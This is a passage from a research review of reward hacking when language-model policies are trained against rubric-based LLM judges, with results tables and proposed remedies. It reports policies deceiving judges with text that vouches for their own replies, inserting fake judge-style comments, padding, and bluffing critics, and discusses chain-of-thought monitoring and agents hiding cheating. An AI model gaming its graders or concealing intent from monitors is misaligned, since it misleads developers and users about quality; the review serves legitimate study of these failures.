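In all four runs the gap correlated with the reference score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so with the weak judge it was no use for deciding when to stop. In tests with three sizes of policy, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% in reference score, while stopping where the training score peaked lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The improvement is small, and the gap is attractive mainly because it takes so little compute.

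The signal measures progress towards replies that the rubric itself shaped, so it can miss what the rubric leaves out. With the strong judge, the signal kept improving until the final checkpoint, but a test without the rubric gave a very different result for the same policy.

### What the rubric leaves out

A judge could apply a rubric perfectly and still reward bad replies if the rubric omits something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three frontier models compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model. The frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they graded without it.

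Without the rubric, the models rated each reply from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave it an overall mark.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

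The training made replies more complete and worse in every other respect. The average reply grew from about 2,100 characters to about 5,800.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts by what each one checks. Criteria that reward a reply for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to verify the reply's accuracy, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fitted neither group. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might be wrong, padded or off the point.

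Training improved the policy on the criteria that carried most of the weight, which reward including something. Its success on these rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added about 13.4 points to its total score. Its success on the other criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%, which lowered the total by less than 0.2 points. The largest single rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria that ask for safety disclaimers, which a policy can satisfy with stock sentences.

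For example, the rubric for the feverish child penalizes only recommending aspirin, so a reply loses no points for inventing a temperature at which fever becomes dangerous, or for burying the emergency signs among twenty less important ones.

Replies that met more of the inclusion criteria also contained more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The longer replies seem to contain more errors because they make more claims. All of this evidence is correlational. The researchers didn't retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric, though they suggest changing the weights, adding criteria for specific faults or revising the rubrics during training.

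The comparison without a rubric probably exaggerates the damage. The graders had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate reply. That is sensible guidance for medicine, but it favors the original model's short replies, as does including conciseness among the five qualities. No doctor or patient compared the two sets of replies, so the 78.4% reflects only the judgments of three models under one set of instructions.

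The result was also milder on HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on accuracy and prohibitions. The overall mark fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, while the same policy's HealthBench score rose by half. A benchmark graded by rubric can miss faults that its rubrics don't cover.

A stronger judge also helped with this problem, but less. In medicine, overall quality as rated by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even the best of the four policies, the science policy trained with the strong judge, beat the original model in only 37.6% of comparisons. It had presumably learned to include things that the questions didn't need.

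### Judges that reason, and policies that deceive them

Two ways to strengthen a judge are to make it larger and to let it reason before giving a score, as generative verifiers do. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Yale University, compared the two. Its reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Scale AI also used as its strong judge. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 164,000 answers to ordinary user requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to reproduce those scores. Some of these small judges output only a score, while others also learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning.

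The researchers then trained three policies, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against each judge for up to 1,200 steps, and had GPT-OSS-120B score the results. The table gives each judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B before the policies were trained against it, with 100 being perfect agreement.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference score during policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, score only | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
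| The same, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 4 billion, imitates the reference judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8 billion, imitates the reference judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |
| 8 billion, learned to reason by RL alone | 86.0 | Stays low or falls |

The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference slightly less often than the 14-billion-parameter judge, but it produced policies with much higher reference scores. It also agreed about as often as the judge in the last row, which failed. Agreement measured before training was therefore almost useless for predicting how well a judge would train a policy. Rafailov and colleagues found something similar for DPO.

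Larger judges that gave only a score delayed the fall in policy quality and raised its peak, but every policy trained against them ended up hacking. A penalty on KL divergence didn't prevent hacking at any of the four strengths tested. A judge that reasoned for about 980 tokens per answer produced better policies than judges that reasoned for about 200 or 43.

The results so far favor stronger judges, but the reference scores of the policies trained against reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. The researchers read more than 100 replies from the highest-scoring policy, which started as Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it was no longer doing what users asked. Every one of those replies contained text aimed at the judge that misrepresented the request and vouched for the quality of the reply.

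GPT-OSS-120B gave these replies high marks, although its instructions already told it to look for answers written to win a high score. The researchers rewrote the instructions several times to target the deception, but the judge still missed it. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each reply with another model's, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. A policy trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers did better still, scoring 86.2% on the section with difficult prompts, within a point of OpenAI's o3. These scores are too high to reflect the real quality of replies from a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters.

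This is more troubling than ordinary overoptimization because the training score and the reference score rose together, so a developer watching both would have seen a great success. The planted-bias experiments in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* showed a milder form of this problem, in which hacked policies kept their scores on a chat test graded by a language model. But the deception in the Meta and Yale study was obvious to anyone who read the replies.

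The finding has limits. The two other policies, both from the Qwen family, didn't reach comparable scores on Arena-Hard, and Liu and colleagues suspect the starting model explains the difference. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B were both released in 2025, and a newer judge might detect the trick. The slow rise in reference score before the jump may also reflect real improvement, but GPT-OSS-120B's scores alone aren't enough to tell.

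GPT-OSS-120B showed no sign of being deceived in this way when Scale AI used it as a training judge. It checked specific criteria, and a judge doing that may be harder to mislead than one asked for a single overall score. The panel of three models from different companies may also have been harder to fool together. Or the Scale AI runs, which ended before step 500, may have been too short for the problem to appear, though steps aren't comparable between the two studies. Neither study tested these explanations.

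### Does the gap close, or does it go out of sight?

On an optimistic reading, the gap between training score and quality shrinks as judges get stronger. Scale AI's strong judge gave a seventh as many undeserved credits as the weak one, kept the exploitation rate flat and cut the loss of overall quality by roughly half or more. On this view, the remaining problems are paying for good judges and writing good rubrics.

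Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, adds evidence from a setting where a program can check the answers. Wang trained small policies on grade-school word problems, using only rewards from a judge that saw no reference answer and didn't reason in writing. The table shows a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against three judges from the same family. The policy started at 61% accuracy on new problems.

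| Judge size (parameters) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| 3 billion | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| 7 billion | 22% | 54% | 61% |

The larger the judge, the less training fooled it. But even the best of the three ended up accepting more than half of the wrong answers, and no judge produced a clear improvement in accuracy. The same training with a program as the grader raised this policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were the obstacle. (An even smaller policy gained nothing clear from either kind of reward.)

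These results also support the pessimistic reading that exploitation persists with stronger judges and becomes harder to see. The answers that fooled the 7-billion-parameter judge were coherent. One solved a problem correctly until the last line, where it gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. A person skimming a sample of such answers could easily miss the mistake, and in medicine or law there would be no program to catch it.

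Neither a judge's size nor its accuracy guarantees that it will resist exploitation. Wang's judges from three families all had 7 to 8 billion parameters, but they differed greatly in how far training fooled them. Qwen was the most resistant and OLMo-2, an open research model, the least. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained policies against two mathematics judges, one of which was a copy of the other with further training in grading. The further-trained judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but policies exploited it in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one. The extra training had made it more willing to accept certain empty answers. Lyu and colleagues had prepared the policies to produce such answers occasionally, so the experiment shows which judge was easier to exploit, not how often an ordinary policy would exploit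 it.

The two readings have the most different implications when policies and judges improve together. Kenton and colleagues argue that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. If a judge resists hacking because it is more capable than the policy, a better judge helps only temporarily, because the next policy will be better too. If its resistance depends only on its own ability, each generation of judges makes training safer, however much policies improve.

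Wang tested whether a judge's resistance to being fooled depends more on its own ability or on its lead over the policy. In one comparison, a policy with half a billion parameters was trained against a judge about six times its size, and a policy with 1.5 billion against a judge about five times its size. If the lead mattered more, the first judge should have taken at least as long to fool. But the first policy learned to fool its judge 3.5 times sooner, and more thoroughly, which suggests that the judge's own ability matters more. A second comparison gave the same result. With only 12 combinations of judge and policy, and two to four runs each, Wang couldn't separate the two explanations statistically.

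In nearly all of those combinations the judge was at least as large as the policy, which is the easy case for the developer. Wang tried one smaller judge, with 0.6 billion parameters against the policy's 1.5 billion, and training fooled it no sooner than it fooled a judge of the policy's size. But the smaller judge wasn't much weaker than the policy, since it could solve 58.5% of the problems itself and the policy could solve 61%.

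## Whether training can be changed so that the judge is harder to exploit

A developer whose policy is already the strongest model available can't switch to a stronger judge. Kenton and colleagues recreated this situation by using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, to judge a larger policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out competition-style mathematics problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon exceeded it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. They kept the judge fixed and changed other parts of the training.

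### A second model that argues

In *debate*, an idea that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, the judge reads an argument against each answer before deciding. Kenton and colleagues set it up as follows:

1. The policy, acting as solver, writes a solution.
2. The same policy, with different instructions, acts as critic and writes a short case against the solution.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solver's final answer is right.
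4. The solver's reward is its share of the votes, and the critic's reward is the remainder. If six votes favor the solver, it earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

After training, the developer keeps only the solver's first answer. Kenton and colleagues therefore accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solver improves.

The sceptics' example shows why this can work. Its flawed judge gave 1.0 to wrong answers with a certain feature and an average of 0.9 to right answers, so answers with that feature came to dominate. Suppose a critic persuades the judge to reverse 30% of its acceptances of those wrong answers and 10% of its acceptances of right ones. The average rewards become 0.70 and 0.81, so training favors right answers. This works if the critic is sufficiently more persuasive against wrong answers than against right ones. If it always persuades the judge, every solution earns zero and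 the solver learns nothing.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers, or about 45%. The researchers care more about the later part of training, when accuracy fell with the judge alone. With debate, it leveled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. A developer training on medical advice can't see when accuracy peaks, so a plateau is much safer. The comparison rests on three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with known answers.

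When trained with the judge alone, the solver learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own. These appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. Solvers trained with debate didn't insert such comments, though they still skipped steps and sometimes claimed that a problem was faulty.

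The critic exploited the judge too, and in early experiments without a word limit, accuracy collapsed. Later experiments limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and subtracted a penalty for any excess. Even then, the critic used bold type and capitals and insisted that the solution contained an irrefutable flaw. A critic instructed to confirm correct solutions ended up behaving just like one instructed to attack. The word limit also keeps the critic from explaining subtle errors in full, since 100 words aren't enough.

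Kenton and colleagues think that players in a debate will exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them. They cite a parallel study by Wells and colleagues, in which debate raised accuracy but the critic increasingly won with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems used in that study were too easy for its starting policy.

Three further experiments show where debate's limits lie:

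- **A weaker judge.** The researchers switched off the judge's private reasoning and cut its verdicts to under 50 words. The critic then bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver write a rebuttal brought accuracy nearly back to the level of the normal judge with one critique.
- **A critic that doesn't train.** An outside model with fixed abilities did no better than the judge alone, so the critic has to improve along with the solver.
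- **A critic trained with known answers.** It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. The judge's response to arguments therefore seems to limit debate more than the critic's ability to find errors.

All of these experiments used problems with one right answer. If a parent asks about a child's fever, the critic could attack almost any reply for leaving something out, and the judge would have no final answer on which to base its decision. Kenton and colleagues call such tasks the most important untested case.

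### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* aims to make a judge harder to exploit by randomly changing which rubric criteria count toward the reward. A criterion such as "well organized" appears in many rubrics, so a policy that opens every reply with a bulleted summary can earn credit for it on many questions. Under *Rubric Dropout*, the judge still marks the whole rubric, but at each training step a program discards a random share of the marks, always keeping at least three, before calculating the reward. The summary therefore doesn't always earn credit. All 16 replies to a question lose the same criteria, so their rewards remain comparable.

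The method adds noise that falls mostly on replies that depend on one criterion. Let cⱼ be the points by which a reply beats its group's average on criterion j, and let each criterion drop out with probability f. Then

average lead = (1 − f) × (sum of cⱼ)

variance of the lead = f(1 − f) × (sum of cⱼ²)

Suppose two replies each lead by 10 points, one through a single criterion and the other through ten criteria worth one point each. With f = 0.5, both lead by 5 points on average, but the standard deviation of the lead is 5 for the first reply and 1.6 for the second. Training should therefore reinforce broad improvement more steadily than a trick that satisfies one criterion. The researchers offer this as intuition, not a proven mechanism.

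Researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 providing the reference score. ResearchQA is a set of research questions that also comes with rubrics. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Criteria dropped | Best reference score | Average reference score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
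| HealthBench Hard | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the reference score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points more than the dropout run averaged later. Dropout is a weaker safeguard than stopping at the right time, but it doesn't require a reference score.

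The medical gains are also small enough to be due to chance. Dropping half the criteria gave the 4-billion-parameter model a late reference score of 26.2, against 23.2 without dropout, but a second run with the same kind of dropout scored 23.1. Almost every other result comes from a single run. On the large model, every dropout rate tried from 20% to 50% scored slightly above the ordinary run, and 60% scored below it.

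Rubrics often state the same requirement more than once, which weakens dropout. One medical rubric in the paper has three criteria about an elbow injury becoming rare after age five. At a 50% dropout rate, all three drop out together only one time in eight. *Block Dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points across two subjects and three model sizes. But the 2.8-point gain was on the medical test with the 4-billion-parameter model, where ordinary dropout had been ahead by 1.1 points in an earlier pair of runs.

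### Making criteria count only together

Dropout still uses a weighted sum, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to that sum. As in the aspirin example, points from easy criteria can make up for missing a hard but important one, so the policy gains little by learning to meet it.

The paper's method, ProRubric, has a language model sort each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. A group earns its points only if the reply meets every criterion in it. The child's rubric could become a 9-point safety group (names the emergency signs, doesn't recommend aspirin) and a 5-point conversation group (asks about fluids, avoids jargon).

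| Reply | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Names emergency signs only; no aspirin | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Asks about fluids, avoids jargon; no aspirin | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Meets all three; recommends aspirin | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Meets none; no aspirin | 0.29 | 0 |
| Meets none; recommends aspirin | 0 | 0 |

The reply that names the emergency signs now ranks first. Grouping also creates ties, so a useless reply and one that is both useless and dangerous each earn zero. When the researchers put a whole rubric into one group, all the replies in about two-thirds of the sets received the same reward, and the policy learns nothing from such sets.

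Each group's description also ends with a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the reply contains. These clauses cover some faults that no criterion mentions.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured its coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the score on each conversation's own rubric. *Appropriateness* is the score on the standard criteria that several physicians approved, which were not used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both, and each result for a trained model is the average of three runs.

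| Reward in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (before RL) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a shorter limit on replies | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One rating for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.1 points, and ProRubric recovered 10.8 of them. Padding alone doesn't explain the loss, because replies that were 42% shorter did hardly better. When asked about a baby with a fever, the policy trained with the weighted sum wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, while the ProRubric policy wrote 5,300 and met both.

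The table also shows that, in medicine, having the judge read the whole rubric and give one rating did just as well as grouping. Gunjal and colleagues had already found that this beat the weighted sum. The gain seems to come from no longer adding up separate marks, rather than from grouping itself. ProRubric had a clearer advantage on science rubrics, recovering 7.5 points against at most 3.2 for methods that kept the original criteria.

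None of the RL policies in the table came close to the untrained model's appropriateness. Training the same model to imitate replies from the rubric data set, without a judge, gave an appropriateness score of 66.3 and about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, imitation lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on difficult multiple-choice science questions by 12 points.

The researchers explain the remaining shortfall with a test they ran before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how much each reward changed on a 100-point scale. Paraphrasing an answer changed the rewards by about one point, so smaller changes are noise.

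| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mention a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Failure clauses penalize the needless test. But under ProRubric, a policy could still delete the key advice, mention one more item and get the same score. ProRubric still adds the groups' scores together, so extra material in one group can offset a failure in another.

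### Attacking the rubric before training

Neither dropout nor grouping adds a criterion that the rubric's author forgot. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for such gaps before training begins. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats these steps for each question:

1. An attacker, which is a language model, writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion and still fail the task.
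2. The judge marks the answer. The attack continues only if the answer earns full marks.
3. A second judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the marks, decides whether the fault is real and serious.
4. A repair model rewrites the rubric to catch the fault.
5. The judge marks the answer again. The system keeps the new rubric only if the answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds the other criteria intact.

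In the example of the feverish child, an attacker might write a reply that meets all four criteria but also claims that a fever below 40 °C never needs a doctor. The repair would add a criterion about such claims. The loop ends after seven rounds, or after three rounds in a row without an accepted change.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. Accuracy in picking the better answer was 70.1% with rubrics that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote in one attempt and 77.1% with the repaired versions. The repairs helped less when part of the attack was removed, with accuracy at 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults and 72.8% when it wrote answers without deliberate faults. The average number of criteria barely rose, so the repairs mostly sharpened existing criteria.

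The gains after RL were smaller. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 2,000 user requests with each kind of rubric. On Arena-Hard, a chat test, the model scored 73.1 before training, 73.0 with first-draft rubrics and 76.2 with repaired ones. On HealthBench Hard, averaged over five aspects of quality, the scores were 35.3, 36.0 and 37.9. These are final scores, and they didn't track a reference score during training, so they can't show that repair delays or prevents the decline. GPT-4.1 graded the policies and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was the training judge, so the two may share errors.

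An attacker also finds only the faults it can invent. A policy produces hundreds of thousands of replies in training and may find others, which is why some methods revise rubrics during training. Yang and colleagues describe two. Rezaei and colleagues compared the policy's replies with reference replies during training and turned the differences into new criteria. Ding and colleagues updated a rubric-writing model alongside the policy. Both resemble retraining a reward model on fresh labels, which Gao and colleagues estimated would raise the peak. But such rubrics can catch a fault only after the policy has shown it and a model has noticed it.

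### Combining and limiting scores

Before rubrics became common, researchers tried to make reward models harder to exploit by using several at once. Suppose three reward models each give an honest reply 6 out of 10, while a padded reply gets 9 from one and 4 from the other two. The padded reply averages 5.7 and loses. If all three models overrate padding as the first one does, the padded reply still wins.

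*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites Eisenstein and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Rubric Dropout takes less compute and resembles an ensemble, since each random subset of criteria acts like a slightly different grader. But one judge still marks every criterion, so if it gives credit for statements that are only related to a criterion, it will do so in every subset.

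Limiting the policy's KL divergence has worked poorly with language-model judges. In the Meta and Yale experiments, no penalty strength prevented hacking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that a penalty restored appropriateness only by stopping learning. At the strength that worked, the policy nearly matched the untrained model on both measures and in reply length.

Programs can check parts of many open-ended tasks. Suppose a program checks the dose in a medical reply for 40% of the reward, and a judge supplies the other 60%. A reply with the wrong dose can earn at most 60% of the reward, however well it flatters the judge. A reply with the right dose earns more than that if the judge gives it over a third of the judge's marks. Among replies with the right dose, though, only the judge's score differs, so the policy can still gain by exploiting the judge.

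The word limit in Kenton and colleagues' debates is an automatic check of this kind, and their method failed without it. The shorter limit in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* brought almost no benefit, because length was not the main fault. Some checkable features are irrelevant to quality. A medical rubric in *Rubric Dropout* requires each of two synonyms for an injury to appear at least twice. A program could verify this perfectly, but meeting the requirement wouldn't improve the advice. Kenton and colleagues point out the opposite problem in programming, where tests don't measure how easy code will be to maintain. Nobody seems to have varied the share of the reward that comes from automatic checks to find out how much is needed to prevent hacking.

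### What the judge reads

Judges are also sensitive to how answers are presented. Landesberg found that comparing two answers nearly tripled the gain that GPT-5 captured in best-of-n. When Kenton and colleagues used comparisons in training, however, the policy exploited the judge faster than when the judge graded one solution at a time. The judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness, and comparison let the policy exploit those preferences more efficiently. Requiring numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, also lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline steeper.

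Developers may deliberately withhold the policy's chain of thought from the judge. In the debates, neither the judge nor the opponent could read it. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* restates the company's rule against grading chains of thought, which is meant to keep them useful for catching misconduct.

A grader rewards answers that look right, so a policy that cheats learns to hide the cheating in its answers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the policy's private reasoning, which is not rewarded for looking right, may reveal intent that the answer conceals. In 2025 OpenAI described a separate model that read an agent's reasoning and actions during programming tasks and was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. If the training reward had penalized such reasoning, the agent could have learned to keep cheating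 without writing down its plans.

Developers have found it hard to avoid grading a model's chain of thought during training. OpenAI accidentally did so with several GPT-5-series models. It found no clear loss in how well its monitors worked, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough such training would make the reasoning less informative. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis in its outside review, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. It reports similar accidents at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

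Withholding the policy's reasoning from the judge makes exploitation easier to notice but doesn't make the judge harder to exploit, and it may deprive the judge of useful evidence. A monitor also has access only to the reasoning the policy writes down, which *Chain of Thought Monitorability* cautions is not all of it.

### Costs and untested combinations

A stronger judge is the natural price comparison. In *Rubric Dropout*, the reference judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. Most of the remedies cost far less:

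| Remedy | Judge's work during training | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Eight votes per exchange, as with the judge alone, but only about half of the exchanges train the solver | Writing critiques; more training steps |
| Rubric Dropout | No change | None; Block Dropout groups the criteria once |
| ProRubric | Two to five verdicts per reply, instead of one per criterion | Rewriting each rubric once |
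| RubricArmor | About 7% more criteria to mark in one test | Up to seven rounds of model calls per rubric |
| Ensemble of three reward models | Three times as many scores | Training the extra models |
| KL penalty | No change | Slower learning |

ProRubric did not measure how much compute its judge used in training, so the saving in that row refers only to the number of verdicts. Debate uses the most compute of the remedies that keep a single weak judge. Its learning rate had to be four times lower to keep the two roles stable, which also lengthens training.

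Researchers have tested few of these remedies together. Debate needed its word limit. Removing ProRubric's failure clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. Adding a KL penalty to ProRubric caused the same loss of learning as adding one to the weighted sum. RubricArmor's RL runs all included a small KL penalty, so the penalty's separate effect is unknown.

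Yang and colleagues call their repairs complementary to dropout but report no run that uses both. Combining them is plausible, since repair adds missing criteria and dropout stops the policy from relying on any one criterion. But RubricArmor's rubrics averaged fewer than five criteria in one test, and dropout always keeps three, so it could remove only one or two. Dropout would remove nothing from a ProRubric rubric with two or three groups.

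## Whether the gains hold up with human experts and in use

One policy in the Meta and Yale experiments earned a very high score on a creative writing test by claiming that its own replies were good, even though the grader had not been used in its training. A good score from a second model is therefore weak evidence that training against a judge has worked. Language models are trained on much of the same text, and often on one another's answers, so a trick that raises one model's score can easily raise another's.

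A stronger check is to have experts in the subject compare replies without knowing which model wrote them. If a question has a known answer that the policy hasn't seen, a program can check the reply. The results of people acting on the replies are even better evidence, but they take time to collect. Most of the gains from rubric training haven't been tested in any of these ways, because language models did the grading.

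### How often judges and experts agree

Experts are also an imperfect standard, because they disagree with each other. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians marked the same 911 criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them, where about 50% would be expected by chance. Their scores for a whole reply differed by 0.235 on average, where the maximum score is 1.

The same work compares language-model judges with physicians on 52 conversations from the original HealthBench. It measures agreement with balanced F1, which gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight and ranges from about 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect agreement. The judges scored between 0.667 and 0.674 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.728 against one another.

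Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, found a similar gap in professional work. GDPval is an OpenAI test built from the real work of 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. Experts from each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's, and a typical comparison took over an hour. The researchers also trained a grader based on GPT-5 to predict the experts' verdicts. A verdict is 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and

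agreement = 1 − |difference between the two verdicts|

Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time on average, and the grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. If guessing scores about 50%, the grader beat guessing by about three-quarters as much as the experts did. The HealthBench judges' margin over guessing was also about three-quarters of the physicians'.

The GDPval grader agreed with experts less when it assessed work by capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favor their own answers. Agreement was highest on work by weak models, because their work is easy to tell from a professional's. A policy becomes more capable during training and often comes from the same model family as its judge, so its answers become more like those on which the grader agreed least with experts.

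Agreement also depends on the type of criterion. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, measured how well three judges agreed with physicians on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges scored 0.81 to 0.83, about the same as their agreement with one another. But GPT-5 scored 0.920 on negative criteria, which describe faults, and 0.768 on positive ones. Negative criteria are probably easier to mark because most replies avoid most of the listed faults. Criteria that reward a reply for including something dominated Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics. If these behave like the positive criteria in *MedRealMM*, a policy trained on them earns most of its reward where judges and physicians agree least.

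Judges may also match some doctors better than others. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese clinical benchmark, collected marks from 90 physicians, most of them residents, and from 45 others, all more senior than residents. On the same measure as the HealthBench comparison, a strict judge using GPT-5.1 scored 0.779 against the first group and 0.738 against the second. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge scored slightly higher, at 0.782 and 0.771. The physicians' agreement with one another also varied with the model that wrote the reply. It was poor in 5–7% of cases for three of the models but in about 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

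Choosing better physicians wouldn't remove much of this disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes only 2.4% of the variation to the individual physician, 15.8% to the criterion, and the remaining 81.8% to the specific case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied, while real medical ambiguity made no difference. Clearer cases would therefore help, but missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

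Random disagreement does little harm to an evaluation because it averages out. If two physicians' scores for a reply differ at random by 0.235 on average, their averages over 1,000 conversations would differ by only about 0.01. A judge's systematic preference remains however many conversations are scored, and training amplifies it. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge agreed with experts only slightly less than the strong one did, yet the medical policy trained against the weak judge got worse. Measuring a judge's agreement with experts before training is a poor substitute for having experts review what the trained policy writes.

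### Who has checked the trained policies

Few studies have had human experts check whether the gains hold up. DeepSeek's proof-writing model is the clearest exception, and the table compares it with policies trained for other kinds of open-ended work.

| Field | Policy | Judge in training | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs | DeepSeekMath-V2 | DeepSeek's proof judge | Mathematical experts | Solved 5 of 6 problems from the 2025 Olympiad |
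| Medicine | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-OSS-120B with rubrics | None; models graded | HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 31.6%, but quality judged without a rubric fell |
| Research plans | Qwen3-30B | A copy of the policy, with rubrics | 25 machine-learning researchers | Preferred to the original model in 70% of comparisons |
| Answers to research questions | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | GPT-4o-mini with rubrics | None; Claude graded | Score peaked during training, then fell |
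| Creative writing | QUBRIC's 32-billion-parameter model | A language model with rubrics | None; a model graded | Score rose from 51.6 to 58.9 |
| Law | The same QUBRIC model | The same | None; Claude graded | Gained 12.6 points on open-ended writing tasks |
| Professional work | An experimental GPT-5 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | OpenAI reports an improvement of unstated size |

In medicine, physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, but models graded the replies in the training studies by Gunjal, Mahmoud and their colleagues. No study appears to have asked physicians to compare replies from a policy trained this way with replies from the model before training, without knowing which was which. This is a serious gap, because the frontier models that graded Mahmoud and colleagues' policy without a rubric mostly preferred the original model. The comparison would take only 50 hours of physicians'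 time if three physicians each read 100 pairs of replies and spent ten minutes on each pair.

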